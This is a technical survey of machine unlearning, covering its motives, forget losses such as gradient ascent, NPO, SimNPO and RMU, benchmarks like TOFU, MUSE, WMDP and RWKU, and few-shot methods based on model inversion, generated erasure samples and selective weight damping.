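# Few-shot unlearning and gradient-conflict mitigation in machine unlearning

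## What machine unlearning tries to do and how it is measured

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it loses some chosen data, fact or ability and keeps everything else. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang proposed it in 2015, and early work mainly studied classifiers, which are models that sort images or records into categories. Much of the research now focuses on large language models, which predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

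Machine unlearning faces two common difficulties. First, whoever wants something removed often has only a few examples of it, which aren't enough to show how far the unwanted material extends. Working from so few examples is called few-shot unlearning. Second, unlearning can damage the rest of the model. This damage is worst when the gradients for forgetting and retaining point in opposing directions, which is called gradient conflict.

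### Why anyone unlearns

The oldest motive for unlearning is the erasure request. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) interprets the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act as requiring applications to delete information in training samples when a user asks. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a second person who makes a request 31 days after the first. The GDPR allows 30 days for each request, so the provider has to unlearn once and then unlearn again on the already altered model. Copyright is a similar motive, and *MUSE* cites lawsuits against GitHub and OpenAI.

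Another aim of unlearning is to remove hazardous knowledge. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous questions, but a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the refusal) can still extract the answer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that a model without the knowledge is safer because a successful jailbreak yields nothing useful. They suggest that a provider serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the full one for approved users such as virologists and security professionals. Unlearning can also repair models that learned from mislabeled examples.

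An unlearning request may be to remove particular texts, or to remove everything about an entity such as a person, a book or a bias. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 180 papers, reports that researchers usually handle requests about an entity by collecting a set of samples about it and unlearning those. This is convenient, but the samples don't fully represent the entity.

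### The model one would like to have

The forget set contains the examples given to the method to show what to unlearn. The retain set contains examples of what the model should still know or do. In the textbook case, the two sets make up the whole training set. In practice, the retain set is often a small substitute for the rest of the training data. For example, Li and colleagues used general encyclopedia text when unlearning hazardous biology.

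Researchers compare an unlearned model with the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forgotten data. Exact unlearning produces that model or one that behaves identically. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model to try to bring it close to the reference. Nearly all work on language models is approximate, because retraining costs too much and outsiders rarely have the original training data.

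Developers who plan ahead can achieve exact unlearning with less compute than full retraining. They split the training data into parts and save copies of the model during training. When asked to remove data, they resume training from a copy that was not trained on it. Qiu and colleagues note that this gives a verifiable guarantee but cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained without this preparation.

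A reference model retrained without a certain news article can still guess some answers about it, and its sentences will share words with the article by chance. A score of zero on the forgotten material therefore usually means that unlearning has gone too far, since the reference model would score higher.

### Losses, gradients and the weighted sum

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on some examples. For a language model, the usual choice is $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the response $y$ after the prompt $x$. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives the right response a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gives it a probability of one in a hundred.

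The gradient $\nabla L$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. It points uphill, so a training step moves the weights a short distance against it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. This sign convention holds throughout, for forgetting as well as for retaining.

Unlearning has two losses to lower. The forget loss $L_f$ falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, and the retain loss $L_r$ falls as it gets better at the retain set. Their gradients are $g_f$ and $g_r$. What Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, call the most popular formulation simply adds the two, with a fixed multiplier $\lambda \geq 0$ on the retain loss:

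$$L(\theta) = L_f(\theta) + \lambda L_r(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(g_f + \lambda g_r)$$

This weighted sum is also called scalarization. The retain loss is typically $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ averaged over the retain set, so the common methods differ mostly in their forget loss.

### Gradient ascent and its successors

The simplest forget loss is the ordinary loss with its sign flipped, averaged over the forget set:

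$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

Gradient descent on this negated loss is the same as gradient ascent on the ordinary one, so the method is called gradient ascent (GA). GradDiff (gradient difference) adds a retain loss to GA, giving $L_{GA} + \lambda L_r$.

Gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of the answer to be forgotten, and this loss has no lower bound. Reducing the probability from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand lowers the loss by 4.6, and each further factor of a hundred lowers it by another 4.6, even long after the model has stopped producing the answer. Zhang and colleagues show in a small classifier that the gradient from an already unlearned example does not shrink, so each further step moves the weights about as far as the last. In their language-model experiments, utility (performance on everything that was not to be forgotten)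 soon dropped to zero and the output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse answers, which here are the forget set:

$$L_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

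Here $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. As the probability of a forgotten answer goes to zero, the bracket goes to $\log 1$, so the loss has a floor at zero. This floor comes from the 1 added inside the logarithm. Without the 1, the formula reduces to gradient ascent apart from a constant.

The gradient gives another view of the same thing. It equals the gradient-ascent gradient with a weight on each example:

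$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

At the first step the two models are identical, $w$ is 1, and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a 20-token answer, $w$ falls to 0.2 once the probability of each token has dropped to a third of its original value, so the example's gradient is a fifth as large as it would be under gradient ascent. For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights drift from their starting values linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. The theorem does not cover language models, though their experiments on those also show slower drift under NPO.

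Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object to the comparison with the starting model. It spreads the effort badly, they argue: NPO keeps pushing on examples that were easy to unlearn and does too little on short answers and on strongly memorized ones. Their variant, SimNPO, drops the starting model and adjusts for the length of the answer, $|y|$. In its default form the loss is

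$$L_{SimNPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\log\left(1 + \pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right]$$

and it too has a floor at zero. Both methods normally run with a retain loss added.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from Li and colleagues, leaves output probabilities alone and scrambles the model's internal representations of the forget data. A representation is the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes from a text; write it $M_\theta(x)$. In the notation of *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), lightly simplified, the loss for a forget text $x_f$ and a retain text $x_r$ is

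$$L_{RMU}(\theta) = \left\| M_\theta(x_f) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \lambda \left\| M_\theta(x_r) - M_{\theta_0}(x_r) \right\|^2$$

where $u$ is a random direction, $c$ is a number that sets the size of the target, and $\theta_0$ are the original weights. The left term drags the representation of hazardous text toward a meaningless point, so the later layers have nothing sensible to work with. The right term holds the representation of harmless text where it was. Since the whole expression is a sum of squares, it cannot run off to minus infinity either.

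### Four benchmarks

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They trained models on all 200 and set the task of forgetting 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical comparison with the retrained reference model. It has no chance level, but by convention a value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting. Model utility is an average of nine scores covering the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts.

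In MUSE, by Lee and colleagues, the model has to forget either a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. The main scores measure how closely the model's continuation of a forgotten passage matches the original (VerbMem), how well it answers questions about the content (KnowMem), and whether an outsider could detect that the text was in the training data (PrivLeak). These scores are compared with those of a model retrained without the text, rather than with chance.

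WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 four-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Unlearning should lower a model's accuracy on WMDP but keep it high on MMLU, a broad four-choice test of general knowledge. Researchers report both scores, and guessing gives 25% on each test.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around 200 famous people. It supplies only the name of the person to forget, with no forget set or retain set. It scores the word overlap between the model's answers and the true ones, which should be low for questions about the person and high for questions about neighboring facts. For example, a model that has unlearned Stephen King should fail to name the author of *The Shining* but still name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film. The overlap score has no fixed chance level.

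All four date from 2024. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for language models, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still uses MUSE and WMDP.

### Reading the scores

Forget quality needs the most care to interpret. For each question, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer. They then test whether the ratios from the unlearned model and the retrained reference could come from the same distribution. A high p-value means that the test did not detect a difference between the models, which is weaker than showing that they are alike. On the 1% task the forget set has only 40 questions, so a fairly different model could pass the test. Model utility is a harmonic mean, so a single score near zero makes the whole figure low.

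A negative PrivLeak value means that the forgotten text is still familiar to the model, and a large positive value means that it is less familiar than text the model never saw, which also reveals that it was once in the training data. On the news task, Fan and colleagues report a VerbMem of 20.75 and a KnowMem of 33.32 for the retrained reference. NPO cut VerbMem from 58.29 to 2.53 but only reduced KnowMem from 62.93 to 56.93, with a PrivLeak of 108.91. The model therefore retained much less of the wording than the reference but kept most of the content. Gradient ascent scored zero on both memory measures and on the questions the model was supposed to keep answering.

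The table's TOFU columns show Fan and colleagues' results for forgetting 5% of the authors. The other columns come from *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026). NPO and SimNPO include a retain loss here.

| | TOFU forget quality ↑ | TOFU utility ↑ | WMDP biology, % ↓ | MMLU, % ↑ | RWKU person ↓ | RWKU neighbors ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
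| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 64.4 | 59.8 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.01 | 0.00 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| GradDiff | below 0.01 | 0.56 | 24.7 | 25.1 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 30.5 | 38.2 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 26.1 | 26.7 | 9.0 | 44.9 |
| RMU | – | – | 28.0 | 50.1 | – | – |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.62 | – | – | – | – |

Gradient ascent reduces accuracy to chance on the hazardous questions, but also on everything else. SimNPO's results differ sharply between benchmarks. On TOFU it is almost indistinguishable from the retrained reference and loses little utility, while on WMDP it lowers general knowledge to within two points of guessing. Part of the reason may be that TOFU's facts are invented and recently added, whereas hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology. Xiao and colleagues were also proposing their own method and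 used these rows as baselines, and a different learning rate or $\lambda$ might have improved the baselines' results. Either way, a good result on one benchmark is poor evidence about another. A low score also does not show that the forgotten material is gone, since it measures only how the model answered the test questions.

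## What a few examples leave unspecified, and how missing data can be rebuilt

TOFU gives the unlearning method all 20 questions about every author it has to forget, so the target is fully specified. Someone who finds a fault in a working model usually has only a handful of bad examples, and the training data may be gone or may belong to somebody else.

In few-shot unlearning, a few examples stand for a whole class, fact or concept, and nobody has a complete list of the training data the model learned it from. This differs from using a coreset, where someone has the full forget set but chooses to use a small subset that works about as well.

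### Which data is missing

Researchers have several names for shortages of data, and the names overlap.

| Setting | Forget examples | Retain examples |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | a few | none, or some |
| Zero-glance | none | some or all |
| Few-shot zero-glance | none | a few |
| Zero-shot | none | none |

Zero-glance and zero-shot methods for classifiers still have one piece of information about the target, the label of the class to remove. *Jellyfish* (2026) attributes the zero-shot setting to Chundawat and colleagues and the zero-glance setting to the UNSIR method.

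"Few-shot" can describe either the data to forget or the data to retain. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) starts from a few images of the class to forget and uses no retain set, while *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a few retained images and has no forget set. "Zero-shot" is also used inconsistently. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) applies the term to a method that has the forget examples but lacks the rest of the training data.

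Song and colleagues argue that the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay, so a provider should delete the forget set first and unlearn afterwards. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, interpret the law more loosely, as permitting providers to keep the data for a while in order to unlearn it. They worry instead about a breach, because providers often process deletion requests in batches, which can leave the data in storage for months, where it could be exposed.

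### The crossed sevens

In *Few-shot Unlearning by Model Inversion*, Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2022) imagine a version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in which every 7 written with a bar through the stem is labeled 2. There are hundreds of these crossed 7s, and a classifier trained on this data classifies them as 2s. The owner notices, finds a few of the mislabeled images and asks for the model to forget them.

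Retraining without those few images has almost no effect, because the model still learns the same error from hundreds of others. Yoon and colleagues measured this on ordinary MNIST, where the crossed 7s are labeled correctly and forgetting them should lower accuracy on them. The original model recognized 98.5% of crossed 7s. Retraining without any of them lowered this to 74.5%. When only 30% of them were removed, the retrained model recognized 94.2%, and when 3% were removed, it recognized 100%. These percentages fit a test set of 137 crossed 7s, so the difference between 98.5% and 100% is two images.

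Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, found the same thing with deliberate sabotage. They added a small white patch to 500 training images, 1% of CIFAR-10 (small color photos in ten classes), and relabeled all 500 as a single class. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Retraining without the images they had identified didn't help when they had identified fewer than 80% of the 500. When they instead swapped labels between cats and dogs, retraining helped steadily more as they identified more of the mislabeled images. How much a partial deletion helps therefore depends on the fault, which the owner doesn't know.

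Goel and colleagues are cautious about using the few known bad images to find the rest. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and results in learning theory suggest that a small sample may not be enough to detect a subtle manipulation in so many dimensions. Still, damping the weights most closely tied to the identified images removed the white-patch fault with only 10% of the bad images known, although it did not help with the swapped labels.

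Even a complete list of the records to delete may not cover all the content to be forgotten. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, trained image classifiers on data that included altered versions of certain images, then retrained them without the originals. They could still reconstruct something close to each original from the retrained model. Language models that had unlearned a single question and answer could still answer many of its 50 paraphrases. Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining does not meet the definition of unlearning as removing a sample's influence. That conclusion seems too general, because a retrained model has never had the deleted record and so exactly meets a request to remove that record. But it fails a request to remove the content, which is nearly always the aim of few-shot unlearning.

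### Three things "forget" can mean

Suppose the owner did find every crossed 7. It would still be unclear what the model should do with the next one. Yoon and colleagues separate three wishes:

- **As if never trained.** The model should behave like one that had no crossed 7s in its training data.
- **Correct the label.** The model should call a crossed 7 a 7. A weaker version, for an owner who knows only that the label is wrong, asks for any answer except 2.
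- **Give an untrained response.** The model should react to a crossed 7 as a network with random weights would, so that its output gives little away. This is a wish about privacy.

The three approaches produce very different models. When Yoon and colleagues retrained without any of the mislabeled images, the new model recognized 74.5% of crossed 7s as 7s, because they look like other 7s. Training with corrected labels gave 100%, and training toward random-network outputs gave 19.0%. If a model is trained without crossed 7s, its training doesn't directly constrain how it classifies them, and its answers often shifted between epochs (passes through the data), especially with a high learning rate or a simple network.

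Their formal definition therefore makes the wish an input. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set, the few examples supplied. The extended target set $F^+$ contains every training example similar to those in $F$. The intention $I$ pairs each input in $F$ with the response wanted after unlearning, and $I^+$ does the same for all of $F^+$. The aim is to come close to a model trained from scratch on

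$$(D \setminus F^+) \cup I^+$$

The first wish corresponds to an empty intention. If $F$ is also complete, so that $F^+ = F$, the definition reduces to the ordinary retrained reference. For the second wish, $I^+$ contains the images with corrected labels. For the third, $I^+$ contains the outputs of a randomly initialized network.

The definition doesn't specify what counts as "similar", and this causes most of the difficulty. A few crossed 7s labeled 2 are similar to other crossed 7s, but also to plain 7s and untidy 2s. In the experiments, the researchers knew that the target was the crossed 7s and could score the result accordingly, but an owner with five bad images has no known target to score against.

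### Targets that do not match a class

The examples can also mislead when there are plenty of them. In *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024) work with CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrow classes grouped into broader ones. They supply the images of boys and girls as the examples, and vary whether the requester wants to remove boys and girls or people in general, and whether the model sorts images into narrow or broad classes. The table gives accuracy on the images the model should forget.

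| Model's labels | Target | Retrained reference, % | Fine-tuning on the rest, % | Gradient ascent, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Boys and girls | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Narrow | All people | 0.0 | 58.2 | 21.4 |
| Broad | Boys and girls | 88.2 | 92.7 | 6.8 |
| Broad | All people | 0.0 | 82.6 | 6.0 |

When the model's labels match what the requester wants forgotten, two simple methods, fine-tuning on the remaining data and gradient ascent, come close to the reference model, which never trained on the forgotten data. If the requester meant all people, fine-tuning fails because the remaining data still contains men, women and babies. If a model with broad labels should forget only boys and girls, gradient ascent removes much more than the requester asked for. The reference model still classifies 88.2% of boys and girls as "people", because it learned the category from adults and babies, but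 after gradient ascent the figure is only 6.8%.

Zhu and colleagues' own method, TARF, uses the model to guess how far the target extends. It begins with gradient ascent on the supplied images and records how much the loss changes on every other training image:

$$\left|\,\ell_{\theta}(x) - \ell_{\theta_t}(x)\,\right|$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on image $x$, $\theta$ the original weights and $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ steps of ascent. Images whose loss moves a lot probably share features with the supplied ones, and TARF treats them as part of the target. It then continues the ascent with decreasing strength while training normally on the images that hardly moved, and finishes with normal training alone. With the broad-label model and all people as the target, accuracy on people fell to 0%, and accuracy on test images was 79.0% against 80.2% for the retrained reference.

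However, TARF needs the whole training set. When a model with narrow labels should forget all people, Zhu and colleagues also assume that the number of further classes belonging to the target is known, although the examples don't specify it.

### Rebuilding the training data from the model

Yoon and colleagues assume much less. Their method uses only the trained classifier and the supplied examples. It makes up for the missing data with model inversion, which works backward from the classifier to produce inputs that resemble the training data.

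The first step trains a generator, a second network that turns random noise and a requested label into an image. Besides the ordinary labels it has one extra label for images like the supplied ones. Several losses shape what it produces:

- **Label loss.** The original classifier should confidently give the generated image the requested label. For the extra label, that means the label of the supplied examples, here 2.
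- **Augmentation loss.** Training usually includes flipped, rotated or cropped copies of each image, so the classifier's output on a realistic image should barely change under these operations. The loss penalizes any change.
- **Target loss.** Images made under the extra label should produce the same average activity inside the classifier as the supplied examples.
- **Batch-normalization loss.** Many image classifiers contain layers that store the running mean and variance of their inputs during training. These numbers are a small summary of the whole training set, and the generated images should match them.
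- **Two general losses.** One favors images in which neighboring pixels are similar, as in natural images. The other keeps the generator from producing the same picture over and over.

The target loss is the new ingredient. Write $\mu_l(B)$ for the average output of layer $l$ over a batch of images $B$, and $B^+$ for a batch made under the extra label. Then

$$\ell_{tar} = \sum_l \left\| \mu_l(B^+) - \mu_l(F) \right\|^2$$

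It compares only averages, since a variance computed from a few images would be unreliable.

The second step filters the generated images, discarding those for which the classifier's prediction is uncertain or changes after a flip or crop. The method then measures each remaining image's distance from the supplied examples in the classifier's last hidden layer. The sorted distances form a curve with a sharp bend between a small group of close images and the rest, and the method automatically splits the images there. The close group stands in for $F^+$ and the rest for the retained data.

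The third step, relearning, depends on the intention. To correct labels, the method fine-tunes the classifier on both groups, with the right label on the target-like images. If the owner knows only that the label is wrong, training pushes the probability of that label toward zero. For the other two intentions, relearning starts with a short phase that uses random labels on the target-like images. This phase is essential when the intention is empty. In a test where the classifier had to forget all 9s, it still recognized 96.1% of them without this phase and none with it. Fine-tuning on generated retained images evidently erases little by itself.

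### What the rebuilt data achieved

The table shows the share of mislabeled crossed 7s that the model recognized as 7s, starting from 0%. The last column gives accuracy on all other digits, starting from 99.4%.

| Intention | Retrained reference, % | All crossed 7s supplied, % | 3% supplied, % | Other digits, 3% supplied, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As if never trained | 74.5 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 98.5 |
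| Untrained response | 19.0 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 97.6 |
| Any answer except 2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| Correct the label | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |

Given 3% of the bad images, a statement of what was wrong with them, and no other training data, the method repaired the classifier almost completely. It did badly at imitating a model never trained on crossed 7s. Supplying every crossed 7 barely helped, so the shortage of examples was not the cause.

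Yoon and colleagues claim to beat earlier methods that had nearly free access to the training data. Those methods scored 91.0%, 48.6% and 0.9% on the crossed 7s, but they weren't designed to correct labels and had no information that the label was wrong, let alone what the right one was. Much of the new method's advantage comes from the stated intention. If the goal is to match a model that never trained on the data, which scored 74.5%, the earlier method that scored 48.6% came much closer than the new one.

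The researchers also tested a single supplied image on ordinary MNIST, where the crossed 7s have correct labels and the instruction was to give any answer except 7 for them. Accuracy on crossed 7s fell from 98.5% to 20.4% with one image, to 11.7% with 3% of them, and to 2.0% with all of them. Accuracy on everything else, including plain 7s, stayed above 98%. One example was enough for the generator and the filter to find most of the subclass. The figures for the untrained response are less dependable, since the paper gives both 31% and 78% for the same task with all examples supplied.

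Color photos were harder. To remove the truck class from CIFAR-10, Yoon and colleagues supplied 150 truck images, 3% of the class. Accuracy on trucks fell from 96.3% to between 0.7% and 4.5%, depending on the intention. Accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 92.7% to between 86.4% and 89.7%. An earlier method with access to the real data had 92.9% accuracy on those nine classes.

An experiment on the mislabeled digits shows where the useful information came from. The researchers switched off the target, augmentation and batch-normalization losses and then restored them one at a time:

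| Losses in use | Crossed 7s corrected, % | Other digits, % |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.3 | 98.5 |
| Target | 98.1 | 93.9 |
| Target, augmentation | 99.9 | 95.7 |
| All three | 100.0 | 99.3 |

The supplied examples, through the target loss, produce nearly all of the correction. They also do some damage, most of which the stored batch statistics repair. Yoon and colleagues tested classifiers with other kinds of normalization, which store no such statistics. With 3% of the 9s supplied, the method still removed nearly all of the classifiers' ability to recognize 9s, but accuracy on the other digits fell from 98.8% to 97.8% with one alternative and 96.4% with another.

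Privacy results were mixed. Yoon and colleagues trained an attacker to guess from the classifier's output whether an image had been in the training data. On ordinary MNIST, the attacker flagged every crossed 7 as training data, even for the reference model, which had trained on none. It was evidently reacting to confident answers, which are weak evidence of membership. Training toward an untrained response with 3% of the examples lowered the rate to 32.5%. But it also made the classifier's internal activity much weaker on crossed 7s than on other digits, averaging 4.1 against 18.0 in the last hidden layer. An attacker who knew this could search for images that produce weak activity.

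### Forgetting a class without any examples of it

GFOES (Song and colleagues, AAAI 2026) handles the few-shot zero-glance setting, in which the provider has deleted every image of the class to be forgotten and kept 5%, 10% or 20% of the images of each other class. At 5%, that is 250 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 25 for CIFAR-100.

Song and colleagues generate images that are deliberately unlike the class to be forgotten, whereas model inversion rebuilds that class. They give these images, called "erasure samples", the forgotten class's label and train the classifier on them in the normal way. If the class is "truck", the classifier learns to attach "truck" to patterns that have nothing to do with trucks, and the old association between the label and real trucks breaks down.

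A good erasure sample has to meet two conditions. The original classifier should find it a very poor example of the class, and training on it should leave the retained classes intact. The generator's loss combines them:

$$L_{gen} = \frac{\alpha}{L_{max}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{min}$$

$L_{max}$ is the original classifier's loss on the generated images under the forgotten label, which should be high. To get $L_{min}$, the method trains a copy of the classifier for one epoch on the generated and retained images, then measures the copy's loss on the retained ones. The method uses $1/L_{max}$ because subtracting $L_{max}$ would give an objective with no lower bound, the same problem gradient ascent has, whereas $1/L_{max}$ can only shrink toward zero. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, adjusts automatically during training toward whichever of $1/L_{max}$ and $L_{min}$ is larger. Song and colleagues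 offer a proof that this process converges, but it adds up inequalities for steps that lower the objective and steps that raise it, and the terms do not cancel as the proof requires, so the evidence for stability comes from the experiments.

The classifier then trains in two phases of one epoch each. The erasure phase uses the erasure samples and the retained images, with a learning rate of 0.004. The recovery phase repairs the damage from erasure by training on only the retained images at a tenth of that rate.

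Accuracy on the forgotten classes was 0% in all 18 combinations of dataset, number of classes and amount of data. This is the right score, because a model retrained without a class would not learn to predict its label. Three of the other methods also reached zero, so the table compares accuracy on the retained classes, with one class forgotten and 5% of the data. Fashion-MNIST consists of small grayscale pictures of clothing. GKT is a zero-shot method, which means it uses no original data.

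| | Fashion-MNIST, % | CIFAR-10, % | CIFAR-100, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92.2 | 90.2 | 71.5 |
| Training from scratch on the 5% | 51.5 | 47.2 | 46.4 |
| GKT | 87.4 | 55.2 | 46.2 |
| UNSIR | 86.3 | 84.0 | 64.2 |
| GFOES | 88.0 | 86.4 | 66.3 |

GFOES scores about two points higher than UNSIR but is much slower. On CIFAR-10 it took 620 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the generator, compared with 27 for UNSIR and about three hours for training from scratch. Song and colleagues' main argument for the extra time is that UNSIR changes mostly the last layer and leaves the forgotten class as a visible cluster in earlier layers, while GFOES breaks up the cluster. They support this with plots and measured weight changes, but did not test how easily the class could be recovered.

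Most of the other comparisons are weak evidence. The experiments gave random noise to methods that need forget examples, including Yoon and colleagues' model inversion, which left 27.5% accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class. That result doesn't show how model inversion performs with the few real examples it was built for. "Retraining" in these experiments means training on the small retained sample, so there is no true retrained reference. Some rows are also suspicious because the forgetting scores for gradient ascent are identical, to two decimals, on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100.

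The ablations, which remove one component at a time, are more informative. These are the results for one CIFAR-10 class with 10% of the data. Before unlearning, accuracy was 85.8% on the class to forget and 90.2% on the rest.

| Images in the erasure phase | Learning rates | Forgotten class, % | Retained classes, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure samples and retained | High, then low | 0.0 | 87.5 |
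| Erasure samples and retained | High in both | 0.0 | 58.7 |
| Erasure samples and retained | Low in both | 33.2 | 88.2 |
| Erasure samples only | High, then low | 0.0 | 60.8 |
| Retained only | High, then low | 11.3 | 77.2 |
| Retained only | Low in both | 38.7 | 88.8 |

Without any erasure samples, two epochs of training on the retained images, first at a high learning rate and then at a low one, reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 11.3%. A large part of the forgetting therefore comes from the high learning rate and the absence of the class. Adding the erasure samples removes the remaining 11 points and, less obviously, raises accuracy on the retained classes by 10 points. The corresponding table for forgetting several classes has an identical last row, which must be a copying error, but its other rows follow the same pattern.

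### How much the model still holds

Both generators depend on information left in the trained classifier, but model inversion needs more of it because it must produce substitutes for all the training data. GFOES has real images for everything except the forgotten class, so it needs the classifier only to identify images that do not look like that class.

The more a method has to rebuild, the more accuracy it loses on complicated images. Yoon and colleagues' method lost at most two points on the retained digits, but between three and six on color photos. GKT, which recovers everything from the model, lost 5 points on Fashion-MNIST, 35 on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100, rising to 41 when it had to forget ten CIFAR-100 classes. With 25 real images per class, GFOES lost about 5 points on CIFAR-100. A small retained sample seems to help more than a better way of inverting the model.

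All of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. The largest was ResNet-50, a network of roughly 25 million weights, and the images were 32 by 32 pixels in at most 100 classes. Song and colleagues started that network from weights already trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, so it had learned from more than CIFAR-100. Neither group rebuilt high-resolution photos or text. Model inversion would face a further problem with large language models, because they generally use kinds of normalization that store no running statistics of the training data.

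An alternative is to save something useful before deleting the data. Newatia and colleagues, who write that "we cannot unlearn from nothing", store the gradient of the loss over the whole training set when training ends. Because the total loss is a sum over examples, subtracting the gradient on the retain set leaves the gradient on the deleted data:

$$\nabla L(F) = \nabla L(D) - \nabla L(D \setminus F)$$

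The RELOAD method takes one step of gradient ascent along this difference, resets the weights that appear most closely tied to the deleted data, and fine-tunes on the retain set. When it unlearned a random tenth of CIFAR-100, accuracy on the deleted images was within 0.3 points of the retrained reference, compared with a gap of 18.8 points for gradient ascent, which had access to the deleted images. RELOAD also corrected a CIFAR-10 model when the researchers had identified only 10 of 100 poisoned images.

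This approach has worked on language models with 7 billion weights, but only for small requests. On TOFU, RELOAD achieved a forget quality of 0.40 and slightly improved utility when forgetting 1% of the fictional authors. At 5% and 10%, it still forgot but could not restore utility. Newatia and colleagues suspect that their repair set, limited to 195 examples by available computing power, was too small for the larger requests.

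## Weakening the parts of a classifier that respond to the examples

Rebuilding the missing data is slow, and the network still has to be trained on the rebuilt images. A faster approach is to find the weights that matter most for the examples, shrink them, and leave the rest unchanged. Goel and colleagues used a method of this kind, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), to remove the white-patch fault with only 10% of the bad images known.

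### Damping weights by their importance

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, give every weight an importance score, which is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight:

$$\omega_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_\theta(x,y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

A high score means that small changes to the weight have a large effect on the loss for those images. SSD computes the score once over the whole training set $D$ and once over the forget set $F$. It changes a weight only if $\omega_i(F) > \alpha\,\omega_i(D)$, in which case

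$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\left(\frac{\lambda\,\omega_i(D)}{\omega_i(F)},\,1\right)\theta_i$$

The threshold $\alpha$ determines which weights are damped, and $\lambda$ adjusts how strongly. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight that is 20 times as important to the forget set as to the training set shrinks to a twentieth of its value, while one that is 9 times as important is unchanged.

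When Foster and colleagues used these settings to remove the rocket class from a CIFAR-100 classifier, SSD changed only 1.7% of the weights. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%. The owner can compute $\omega_i(D)$ after training, store it, and then delete the training data.

SSD needs the labels of the forget images, because the loss depends on them. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, remove this requirement in a variant called LFSSD. It replaces the loss with the squared length of the network's output vector and averages the size of the gradient:

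$$\Omega_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left|\frac{\partial \|f_\theta(x)\|^2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

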